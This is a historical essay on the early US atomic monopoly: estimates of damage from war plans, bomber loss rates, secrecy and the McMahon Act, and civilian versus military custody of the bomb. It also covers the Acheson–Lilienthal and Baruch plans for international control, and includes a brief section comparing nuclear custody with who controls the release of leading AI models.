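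The officers made their estimate in two ways. First, they took industries for which they had reasonable information, such as oil and steel, and worked out which plants were close enough to a planned explosion for the blast to put them out of use. They expected severe damage to 60 to 75 per cent of oil refining, 35 to 50 per cent of raw steel production and 65 to 80 per cent of aircraft engine production, but negligible damage to electric power. Second, and more crudely, they estimated how much of the built-up area of Soviet cities the bombs would damage and used this as a guide to the share of industry affected, reasoning that factories are mostly in cities. They knew that their figures looked more precise than their information justified.

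The committee concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Of the 28 million people in the 70 cities, up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured. The committee expected Soviet industry to recover, though less efficiently than Germany's, which until 1944 had kept up war production under heavy bombing and even increased its output of some essential goods.

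They did not think the attack would end the war, make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control of the population. They expected most Soviet people to take the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda was true and to become more willing to fight. The attack would not seriously hamper the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken later as its fuel ran out, but nobody could say when, because nobody knew how much fuel it had stored.

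The planners had assigned no bombs to the Soviet atomic project, and the committee agreed that they knew too little about its plants to target them. They also did not expect bombs aimed at the 70 cities to destroy much of the project by accident. The largest attack the United States could have made in the spring of 1949 would therefore have left most of it intact.

Even so, the committee favoured using the bomb early, which it considered the only way to do serious damage to Soviet industry quickly and a way to reduce Allied losses in the rest of the war. It recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions, but thought that the speed of the attack would slow Soviet recovery and that nobody could firmly predict its effect on morale. They sent the report to the Secretary of Defense on 28 July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic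 test.

### How many bombs would have arrived

Vandenberg answered Forrestal's first question in December 1948 by assuring the other chiefs that the attack would work as planned. He believed that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, that the Soviet Union had few fighters able to fly at night or in bad weather, and that its radar gave too little warning. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, objected that the known facts did not support Vandenberg's assumptions. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, so it had its own reasons to doubt the bombers. But the Joint Intelligence Committee, which had no such interest, largely agreed with Denfeld in March 1949. It had so little information that it might have underestimated the Soviet defences. It also found no support for the Air Force's claim that Soviet industrial output would fall by 50 per cent.

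The Joint Chiefs passed the problem to a new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which reported on Offtackle in February 1950. According to Battle, its analysts found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights the plan required, and would lose half its bombers in a daytime attack or a third in a night attack.

The analysts produced their loss rates for a different plan, but the rates allow a rough calculation for Trojan, assuming that every bomber lost goes down before it drops its bomb. Trojan required 147 bombs for 70 cities, or about two per city. At the night rate, with a third of the bombers lost, 98 bombs would arrive, or 1.4 per city. At the day rate, with half lost, about 74 would arrive, or barely one per city. In January 1949, when the plan came into use, the United States had only about 110 bombs. If it had sent all of them, about 73 would have reached their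 targets by night, and about 55 by day, which is fewer than the 70 cities on the list.

Harmon and colleagues calculated how the damage and deaths would change if some of the bombs did not arrive. If all of them arrived, 35 per cent of the country's urban area would suffer at least superficial damage and 3 million people would die (their earlier figure, rounded). If half arrived, the figures would be 18 per cent and 1.5 million. A daylight attack in 1949 might therefore have done about half the damage in their main estimate.

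This calculation could be wrong in either direction. More bombs might have arrived, because some of the lost bombers would have dropped theirs before being shot down. But the calculation also leaves out aircraft that broke down, crews that could not find the city and airfields that could not handle the bombers. These corrections hardly matter for 1947, because if all 13 bombs had been ready and a third of the bombers had been lost, eight or nine bombs would have reached the Soviet Union, compared with the 34 that the planners of Broiler wanted.

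### Whether the monopoly was decisive

The best argument that the monopoly gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is based on how fast the American stockpile was growing. At the 1949 rate, the country was building about ten bombs a month, and the Soviet Union had none to retaliate with. The Harmon committee studied only the first month of a war. In a longer war, the United States could have kept bombing with new weapons from factories that no enemy could easily reach, and the committee expected further attacks to increase Soviet industrial losses. The advantage also outlasted the monopoly. In 1951, the United States had 438 bombs, while the Soviet Union still had only a handful that it could deliver.

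The American force was also weak partly by choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget, and Truman held them to less than $15 billion because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviet Union. By 1953, during the Korean War, the military budget had reached $48 billion. If the government had set out in 1945 to dominate the world, it could have built bombs and bombers sooner.

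The Soviet army could reach Western Europe before the bombing took effect. Battle gives figures of 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 European and American ones. Divisions are a rough measure, since armies keep many of them below full strength in peacetime, but even a much smaller Soviet force would have outnumbered the defenders. Condit describes an American strategy that conceded the initial loss of Western Europe and eastern Asia. Although the United States could destroy Soviet cities, atomic bombs were a poor means of driving the Soviet army out of the countries that the United States most wanted to protect.

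Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, which is the obvious evidence against the committee's view that bombing would not force a surrender. But by then Japan had lost most of its navy and was facing invasion, whereas the Soviet Union in 1949 would have been at the start of a war, with its army advancing. Moody allows that Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be an exception to the general pattern that bombing has seldom broken a population's will to fight.

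Part of the disagreement between the two sides is over which year to judge. In 1946 or 1947 the United States could have destroyed a few Soviet cities, which would not have won a war, let alone given it control of the world. By the middle of 1949 it could have killed millions of people and might have won a long war if large armies had finished it. Even then it could not reliably have found and destroyed the Soviet atomic plants, so its lead is hard to call decisive when it could not have kept the Soviet Union from catching up.

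The monopoly was still useful for defence. Freedman and Michaels (2019) argue in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* that it let the United States put off hard choices about military strategy. The government could demobilise, keep military spending low and rely on the threat of using the bomb against an aggressor. This worked as long as nobody tested the threat, but it gave the government less reason to find out whether its bombers could carry out such an attack.

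The timing also limited what people who wanted to exploit the monopoly could do with it. More than nine-tenths of the bombs the United States had in the summer of 1949 were built in the previous two years. It had only about nine when Baruch presented his plan in 1946, so an attack on the Soviet Union that year, which some people proposed, would have had to rely on about that many.

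## Keeping the secret and deciding who controls the bomb at home

The number of bombs was secret because the whole project had been secret. During the war, hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew it existed, and Groves divided the work so that most people inside it knew only their own part. When the war ended, the government had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep and which Americans should control the weapon.

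### Bohr's appeal in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the question before there was a bomb. He reached England in October 1943 and joined the British scientists working in the United States. Oppenheimer later recalled Bohr's reasoning in The New York Review of Books. Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was sure that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace. He expected an arms race because he thought plants that took an immense effort to build in 1943 would be much easier to build in 1953 or 1963. Oppenheimer thought Bohr had somewhat overestimated how much easier it would become.

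Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet Union early, without handing over the bomb's design. He later explained in a letter to the United Nations (held by the Nuclear Museum) that early talks among the wartime allies about their future security might have created the trust they needed to cooperate on other matters.

He put this to Churchill on 16 May 1944, after a five-week wait. According to the blogger johnw, who draws on the recollections of Bohr's son Aage, Churchill gave them half the promised hour, lectured them "like schoolboys" and refused to consider approaching the Soviets. Bohr tried again six days later in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). He pointed out that physicists all over the world already knew the principles, and that the work was proving easier than anyone had expected. But he only hinted at the implications, and he spent much of the letter praising Anglo-American friendship.

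Roosevelt met Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed to like his ideas. Three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short agreement, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb and seeking an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians".

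Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so an approach to Stalin would have told him little he did not know. It might have changed how he saw American intentions, though there is no good evidence that he would have agreed to controls. Roosevelt and Churchill could have learned something from his answer while giving up little. After Hiroshima, any such approach looked more like a threat.

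### Stimson's memorandum

In July 1945 Stimson thought the United States should go slowly in sharing the bomb until the Soviet Union had put its proposed constitution into effect. He had changed his mind by 11 September, when he wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal reform and that such a demand would make an agreement less likely.

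Stimson thought the Soviets would certainly try to build a bomb if the United States and Britain kept it to themselves. He cared less about whether they needed four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded. He expected Soviet distrust to grow if American diplomats went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He admitted that his policy was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might give them the bomb a little sooner, but he considered the risk of deepening their distrust greater.

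He proposed a direct American offer to Moscow, after discussion with the British. The three countries would stop improving and making bombs. The United States would lock up its existing bombs, and no country would use one unless all three governments agreed. They would also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the agreement would eventually come under the United Nations. He warned especially against starting with a large conference, because he thought the Soviets would not take proposals from many small countries seriously.

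Stimson's memorandum did not explain how anyone would check that the Soviets had stopped work. He relied on a lesson from his own life, that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. Acheson's own memorandum to Truman filled this gap. According to the summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Acheson called secrecy futile and dangerous and proposed that both sides give up further bomb-making under adequate inspection. He wanted to begin the talks without disclosing much that was not already public.

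### The cabinet and the case for secrecy

Truman's cabinet discussed the question on 21 September. According to the notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson argued that there was no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present simply agreed with him. Three others, led by Julius Krug, wanted a delay to let tempers cool, and Krug suggested six months.

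Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, led the opposition. He doubted that other countries would give anything in return, and he recalled that the United States had scrapped much of its navy after the First World War and then remained complacent until Japan attacked. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to "carry a big stick". Truman pointed out that he was thinking of exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge, so Vinson was objecting to something no one at the meeting had proposed.

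The press repeated the mistake. *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past that quotes the *New York Times*, said that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia and that the Army was strongly opposed. But Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson as Secretary of War, supported Stimson's memorandum. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* adds that Stimson had not recommended telling anyone how to make the weapon.

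Groves had the best-informed case for keeping the lead. In his April memorandum to Stimson, he argued that the country would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if it stayed ahead. Byrnes agreed. In October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes said he had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks in the president's message to Congress. He wanted to see first whether the victors could work out "a decent peace". James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, asked whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

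Stimson thought the bomb would ruin relations with Moscow unless the two governments dealt with it early, while Byrnes thought they could not control the bomb until relations improved. Stalin had made his own bomb a national priority in August, before Stimson wrote, which counts against Stimson's hope of heading off a race, though relations did not improve while Byrnes waited.

Truman raised international control with Congress in October, against Byrnes's wishes. He and Byrnes then took up Vannevar Bush's plan to negotiate through the United Nations, an approach Stimson had advised against. According to an Energy Department history that OSTI publishes, the plan appealed to Byrnes partly because it let him put off dealing directly with the Soviets.

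### Why the government published the Smyth Report

When officials argued over what to tell the Soviets, the government had already made a good deal of information about the bomb public. In his statement on Hiroshima, *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*, Truman promised to withhold the technical processes of production but added that the United States did not normally hide scientific knowledge. Within a week the Army released the Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned during the war from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist.

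Groves favored secrecy, but he needed a line between what people could discuss and what they could not. After Hiroshima, reporters would question thousands of scientists and engineers who, without Smyth's report, would have had to guess what was still secret. Once it was published, they could talk about anything in it but had to keep quiet about the rest. Smyth also thought that citizens needed basic information to judge atomic policy.

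The Smyth Report covered the physics and the general methods of separating uranium and making plutonium, but left out the method of crushing plutonium with explosives. A rival could still learn from the report which methods had worked, and so waste less time on those that had not.

### The McMahon Act and the break with Britain

Congress imposed stricter secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It created a category of "restricted data", which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment somebody discovered it, unless the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries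 on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

Congress made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country could use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also promised full collaboration after the war for "military and commercial purposes", according to the fuller text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, Truman recalled that before the bill passed, Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, feared it would stop the United States from sharing secrets with any foreign power, Britain included.

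Secrecy helped to produce this result. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted. According to an editor's note to the text of Roosevelt and Churchill's Hyde Park agreement, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy after Roosevelt died, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In September 1944 Bush had written, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that he was "appalled" because Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill without his American advisers and had only partly thought the matter through.

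In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information in certain areas and cooperate over raw materials (Truman Library, 1949). The arrangement also cancelled the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost what remained of its say over American use of the bomb. By then the British government had decided to build its own, which it tested in October 1952. Britain might have built one without the Act, but the Act gave it a strong reason to do so and forced it to repeat work its scientists had helped the Americans do.

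### Civilian or military management

The May-Johnson bill, the first on atomic energy, would have left much of the control with the armed forces. In his memoirs, reproduced by Papers Past, Truman described it as a plan for a kind of permanent Manhattan Project under military control. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and in November 1945 Truman asked for amendments to put civilians in charge. McMahon's bill gave the plants, the fissile material and the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Lilienthal and four other civilians ran.

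The commissioners had to defend themselves against Congress as well as the armed forces. In 1948 Republican leaders would not let the Senate consider Truman's nominations of all five for full terms, and Congress instead extended their existing terms by two years. Truman complained in a statement that this gave the programme an air of "partisan politics" (Truman Library, 1948), but he signed the bill because their terms would otherwise have run out that August.

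The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs, meaning physical and legal possession. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the Commission argued that the military did not yet have the training or facilities to look after such complicated devices. The Joint Chiefs replied that they could not use the bombs promptly or effectively without holding them.

On 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, formally asked for military custody of the bombs. He argued that divided control risked confusion after a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle a weapon before using it in combat, and that the Air Force could spread the bombs among its bases if it held them. He also expected military experience to improve new designs. All the service chiefs and secretaries supported him.

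Lilienthal answered that the dispute was only partly about technical skill. It was also about whether civilians or soldiers should control the bomb, which was for the president to decide. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, then compared the armed forces to salesmen who learn what customers dislike about a product. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon", and said that it killed women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, objected that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

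The whole meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Forrestal also recorded, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), that Truman meant to keep responsibility for using the bomb. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request, and on 24 July he announced publicly that custody belonged to the civil authorities.

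Forrestal had a reasonable case. A crew that has never handled a real bomb may fail when it has to use one, and the Air Force had many other problems in 1948. But Truman had to weigh this against the chance that officers who held the bombs would come to treat them as ordinary weapons, and Symington and Royall had just given him reason to worry about that.

### The president's decision

Truman had claimed the final say over the bomb three years earlier, but only after the attacks on Japan. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the website The President and the Bomb, describes how this happened. Stimson gave the formal approval for the first strikes, and Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's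 chief of staff, replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

For almost three years nobody wrote down a general rule on who could order an atomic attack. In May 1948 Royall raised the question and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might order one on their own initiative. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it. Edmund Gullion, a State Department official, thought the authority must lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs, according to *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"* from The President and the Bomb.

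The National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, answered in NSC-30, a paper of September 1948. Its staff left the decision to use the bomb to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required", and declined to say when, or whether, he should use it. The armed forces were to plan on having it. The staff feared that any public sign of doubt about using it might encourage a Soviet attack and frighten Western Europe, which relied on the bomb for protection. They also thought that any decision by the American people should wait for an actual emergency.

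This last argument is weak, because an emergency would leave the public no time to decide. John Hickerson of the State Department saw a similar danger for the president, who might have to choose within a few hours and without enough information. The paper gave the decision to the president but did little to help him make it well.

Truman approved the paper tacitly. He told military leaders a few days later that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. His sole authority had no firm basis in law. The 1946 Act let him transfer weapons to the armed forces but did not specify who could order their use, although the White House claimed in 1950 that this authority was his "by law". In practice his control depended on keeping the bombs out of military custody. He gave the armed forces no complete weapons until 1951, and never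 more than nine. Eisenhower later gave them most of the stockpile, but the president kept the authority to use it.

### What secrecy cost in oversight and planning

The president himself did not always have the facts he needed. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, October 26, 1945* (1945), a set of notes that seem from their contents to date from December, records Patterson's complaint that a congressional committee had leaked nearly all of his secret testimony. He was glad he had not told it the number of bombs, and the cabinet generally agreed that congressional committees should not know everything. Truman then said that he did not know the number either, and Forrestal and Wallace told him that he should.

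The leak was a real reason for caution. But without knowing the number of bombs, Congress could not judge whether the country had too many or too few, and the war planners did not know the number either. In July 1948 Truman defended secrecy as necessary in an insecure world, though in the same statement he called it "a handicap to productivity" in research (Truman Library, 1948).

### Who controls a leading AI

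The dispute over custody has a modern counterpart in the question of who may use or release the most capable AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledges that releasing a model is not like launching a missile, because the harm comes later, when other people use it to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. But she thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she reports similar unease about the heads of AI companies.

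The comparison is fair in that both have the final say, but their authority comes from different sources. Truman was an elected president who took the decision away from officers he did not trust with it. The head of an AI company can decide because the company owns the model. The board can dismiss its head, though this may not work well in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

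Under Truman's arrangement, one agency made and stored the bombs, the armed forces would deliver them, and the president decided whether to use them. An AI company normally builds, stores and runs its own models and decides when to release them. It can also use a model in its own research long before releasing it, so a rule that covered only releases would miss some of the most important uses.

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that the federal government should take a central role. They admire the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies develop nuclear power under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. But the Commission was supposed to both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because those jobs conflicted. A federal AI agency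 charged with keeping the United States ahead would face the same conflict when it had to decide whether to delay an American model.

Gibbons argues for giving the US government time to work out how to deal with these dangers. One option would be to require companies to get consent from a second party, in government or elsewhere, before using or releasing their strongest models. Forrestal's objection would apply here too, because a company that needed permission might respond too slowly to an attack by someone else's AI. The government could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which defensive uses the company could begin at once.

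Whoever gave that consent would need to know which models the company had, including the unreleased ones, and what each could do. Otherwise they would be in Truman's position at the end of 1945, when he alone could order an atomic attack but did not know how many bombs he had.

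## Designing a plan for international control

By late 1945 Truman had promised to seek international control of atomic energy but had no plan for it. In the Agreed Declaration of 15 November, he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada argued that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Between that November and the following June, American officials drew up four plans, each developed from the last. All four would have ended with no country owning a bomb. They differed over who would run the mines and plants, and over how much each country had to give up before it could be sure the others were complying.

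### Bush's stages

Bush sent the first of these plans to Byrnes in November 1945. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it was the first to divide the process into stages. The United Nations would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists free access to basic research in every country. It would then set up an inspection system, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, leaving the most secret manufacturing methods until last. The governments would promise to use what they learned only for commercial purposes. At the end, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

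That left the question of what to do with American bombs in the meantime. In a supplement to the plan, *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the United States keep making the explosive material but store it as metal bars. Once an inspection system was working, it would invite inspectors to look at the bars. The United States would lose only the ability to attack without warning, since it would need time to turn the bars into bombs. The idea was surprisingly generous for Groves, but it would not have reassured Moscow much, because the United States could reverse the step whenever it liked.

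In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised Bush's plan for Byrnes to take to Moscow. It kept the stages but allowed governments to start one before they had finished the last. This would have sped up the process, but it weakened the main purpose of the stages, which was to let each side check on the other before going further. The General Assembly's instructions to UNAEC, as the Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported them, returned to "separate stages", with the success of each preparing the way for the next.

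### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

Acheson's committee appointed Lilienthal's consultants in January 1946. The group consisted of Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and executives from the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Monsanto and General Electric. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked on little else for seven weeks. At first they expected only to list the options with their strengths and weaknesses, but by March they had agreed on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, explains how they reached it.

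They started with the most popular idea, a ban on atomic bombs that international inspectors would enforce. But a country making fuel for power stations does most of the same things as a country making bombs. Both mine uranium, and both may run reactors that produce plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a plant's owners intended to do with its product.

Inspectors would also have to work throughout the process, because watching any single point would not be reliable enough. The consultants cited an estimate that one nationally run gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Companies would resent strangers learning their industrial secrets, and the consultants thought Americans would dislike this as much as anyone.

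They also did not believe that good people would take the job. An agency that only looked for cheating would attract the kind of men who had once joined Prohibition squads. It would also soon fall behind the scientists it was supposed to watch, and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's most important objection to relying on inspection was that it would leave in place the rivalry that drives countries to build bombs. If every country could legally build up a stock of uranium and a set of reactors, each would suspect its neighbours of planning to use them for bombs, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

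Later experience suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection in general. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspected nationally owned reactors for decades, and few of the countries inspected have built bombs. But most of those countries had agreed not to seek the bomb and either had an ally to rely on or were in a stable region. The consultants had to design a system that would work between the United States and the Soviet Union.

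### Making the act illegal

They proposed to take the dangerous work out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that made fissile material. Countries and companies could do the remaining, less dangerous work.

This would spare inspectors from judging anyone's motives. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run reactors that made plutonium, any other such mine or reactor would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light", and they thought that a government could hide one illegal mine or plant but not the whole chain of work from ore to bomb. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which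 could ask the government to let inspectors in.

The scheme depended on uranium being a bottleneck. The consultants were confident, correctly, that it was the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. They also believed that rich ores occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area the Authority had to survey. But Summerscales reports that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control every mine.

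Although it was meant to abolish the bomb, the Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives. The consultants thought that if nobody studied the subject, the Authority would not recognise a new kind of weapon when somebody else began to build it. They also hoped that the chance to develop a new industry would attract able scientists, who would learn what was going on in each country's laboratories while helping to run them.

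### "Dangerous" and "safe" work

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it went a long way towards solving one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making that into a weapon. This definition put mining, uranium separation, plutonium production and research on explosives under the Authority.

The consultants' "safe" list began with radioactive tracers for medicine and science, which posed no risk of a bomb, and small research reactors, which made too little fissile material to matter. The most doubtful entry was large power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. Countries could run these under licence as long as the reactors contained no extra uranium or thorium that might be converted into bomb material. The Authority would lease out the fuel and keep ownership of it. The consultants expected the line between the two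 lists to move as the science changed, and said that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

The consultants could allow private power reactors only because they believed that fissile material could be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope of the same element that would spoil it for bombs but not as fuel. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but share the same chemistry, so a thief would need a separation plant to remove the added one. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run every power station itself, and the consultants worried that centralising so much power would seem too great a sacrifice for security. Even with denaturing, the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one more from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel.

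The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Newspapers and the public expected more from denaturing than Barnard and colleagues had claimed, so Groves called together a dozen leading Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to clarify. The State Department published their statement on 9 April 1946. The scientists thought that a country would probably need between one and three years to build the separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But a country that already had secret plants would need only months, so they advised against counting on even one year's warning. They added that denaturing would sometimes weaken a bomb rather than prevent it.

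This last warning proved to be the important one. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, and most modern power stations use uranium too dilute for a bomb, but it does not work for plutonium. The added isotope, plutonium-240, releases stray neutrons that tend to set off the explosion too early, but the result can still be a powerful bomb. The United States successfully tested one made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Zaidi and Dafoe go slightly too far when they write that denaturing is not technically possible, since it works for uranium. Its failure with plutonium was still a serious problem for the plan, because the Authority would have had to move plutonium-fuelled power reactors to the dangerous list and either run them itself or do the close monitoring that the consultants had said was impossible.

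### Spreading the plants between countries

In 1946 all the big plants were in the United States. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that other countries' only protection against these plants was America's peaceful intentions or a secret programme of their own. The group wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a large advantage.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not expect the proposed Atomic Development Authority to be able to defend its plants. A few United Nations guards would be only a token force against the army of the country where a plant stood. If a government seized a plant, other countries would know at once that it was preparing for war, and they could seize the plants on their own territory. To lengthen the warning time, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small, and dilute or denature them where it could.

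This is a clever arrangement, but it gives the victims of a violation only an even start. The country that broke the treaty would choose the moment and could prepare its engineers in advance. The plan also required the United States to help put plants on Soviet soil, which would have been hard to get through Congress in 1946. Under the consultants' plan, any country could have built a bomb within a year or so, but not without the others knowing.

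### What Baruch changed

Baruch spent the spring of 1946 revising the report. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted to be more than a messenger for other people's ideas, to limit what the United States would lose if the plan failed, and to leave more room for private companies. Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority but made four main changes.

The best known was Baruch's insistence that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. He argued that a bomb would leave no time for debate, and that a treaty nobody could enforce would give honest countries a false sense of safety. The demand was especially awkward because less than six months earlier, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945), Byrnes had accepted the Soviet request that UNAEC report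 to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Baruch's second change was to add penalties. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. This addressed a real gap, because the consultants had designed a system of warnings but said almost nothing about how governments should respond to one.

Acheson thought that both changes were useless and harmful. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other powers would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. Since only the United States could punish the Soviet Union swiftly, he expected Moscow to see the clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an anti-Soviet alliance. Zaidi and Dafoe also call the veto probably worthless strategically. Walter Lippmann, an influential American newspaper columnist, thought that Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. Punishing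 a whole country meant war, so Lippmann wanted international law to apply to individuals, so that courts could act against an official or a scientist who broke it.

Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. The consultants wanted the Authority to carry out all uranium mining and refining. Under Baruch's plan, it would own or manage only the activities that might threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch and his advisers came from finance and mining, and they doubted that an international body could sensibly take over mines that also produced gold or other metals. But the change weakened the consultants' plan, because if private companies could lawfully mine uranium, a private uranium mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to track where the ore went.

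Finally, Baruch insisted on surveying Soviet raw materials at the start. The consultants had also said that the Authority must begin with raw materials and that everything else depended on them, but they had left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. Baruch made the survey a condition that the Soviets had to meet before the Americans gave up anything substantial.

Summerscales contrasts Baruch's enforcement with the "trust-based regulation" of the earlier report. This description is somewhat unfair to the consultants, who had asked what would happen if a country signed the treaty intending to cheat. They expected warnings and spare plants to protect the other countries, whereas Baruch relied on threats.

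### A ledger of the stages

The table shows what each country would have given up if the process had followed the order Acheson's committee outlined: raw materials, then plants, then explosives. It puts the American bombs at the end, as Baruch did. Nobody negotiated a detailed timetable, so the later rows are a reconstruction.

| Stage | United States gives up | It cannot take back | Soviet Union gives up | It cannot take back |
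|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in UNAEC | Some secret theory | The theory | Nothing | Nothing |
| Control of uranium and thorium | Its mines, and most of its remaining scientific secrets | The scientific secrets | Its mines, and its right to keep foreign surveyors out | The secrecy of its deposits |
| Control of plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the skills for running them | The skills, and its position as the only country with such plants | Its own reactors and separation plants | The time lost on its own project |
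| Control of weapons | Its bombs, the Los Alamos laboratory and its bomb designs | The designs, and the bombs once it has dismantled them | The right to build a bomb | Little more |

Acheson's committee estimated that the theory in the first row might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. The committee did not know that Fuchs and other spies had already given the Soviets better information, so the theory would have saved them much less time.

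The survey in the second row was much worse for the Soviet Union. American analysts were badly wrong about how much uranium it had, and in 1949 American war planners still knew too little about its atomic plants to target them. Surveyors travelling through the Urals and Central Asia would have corrected the uranium estimates and might also have given the planners the information they needed. If the agreement had then broken down, the Soviet Union could have taken back its mines, but the United States would have kept what it had learned, along with its own bombs and plants. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could gain the early benefits and then leave the agreement.

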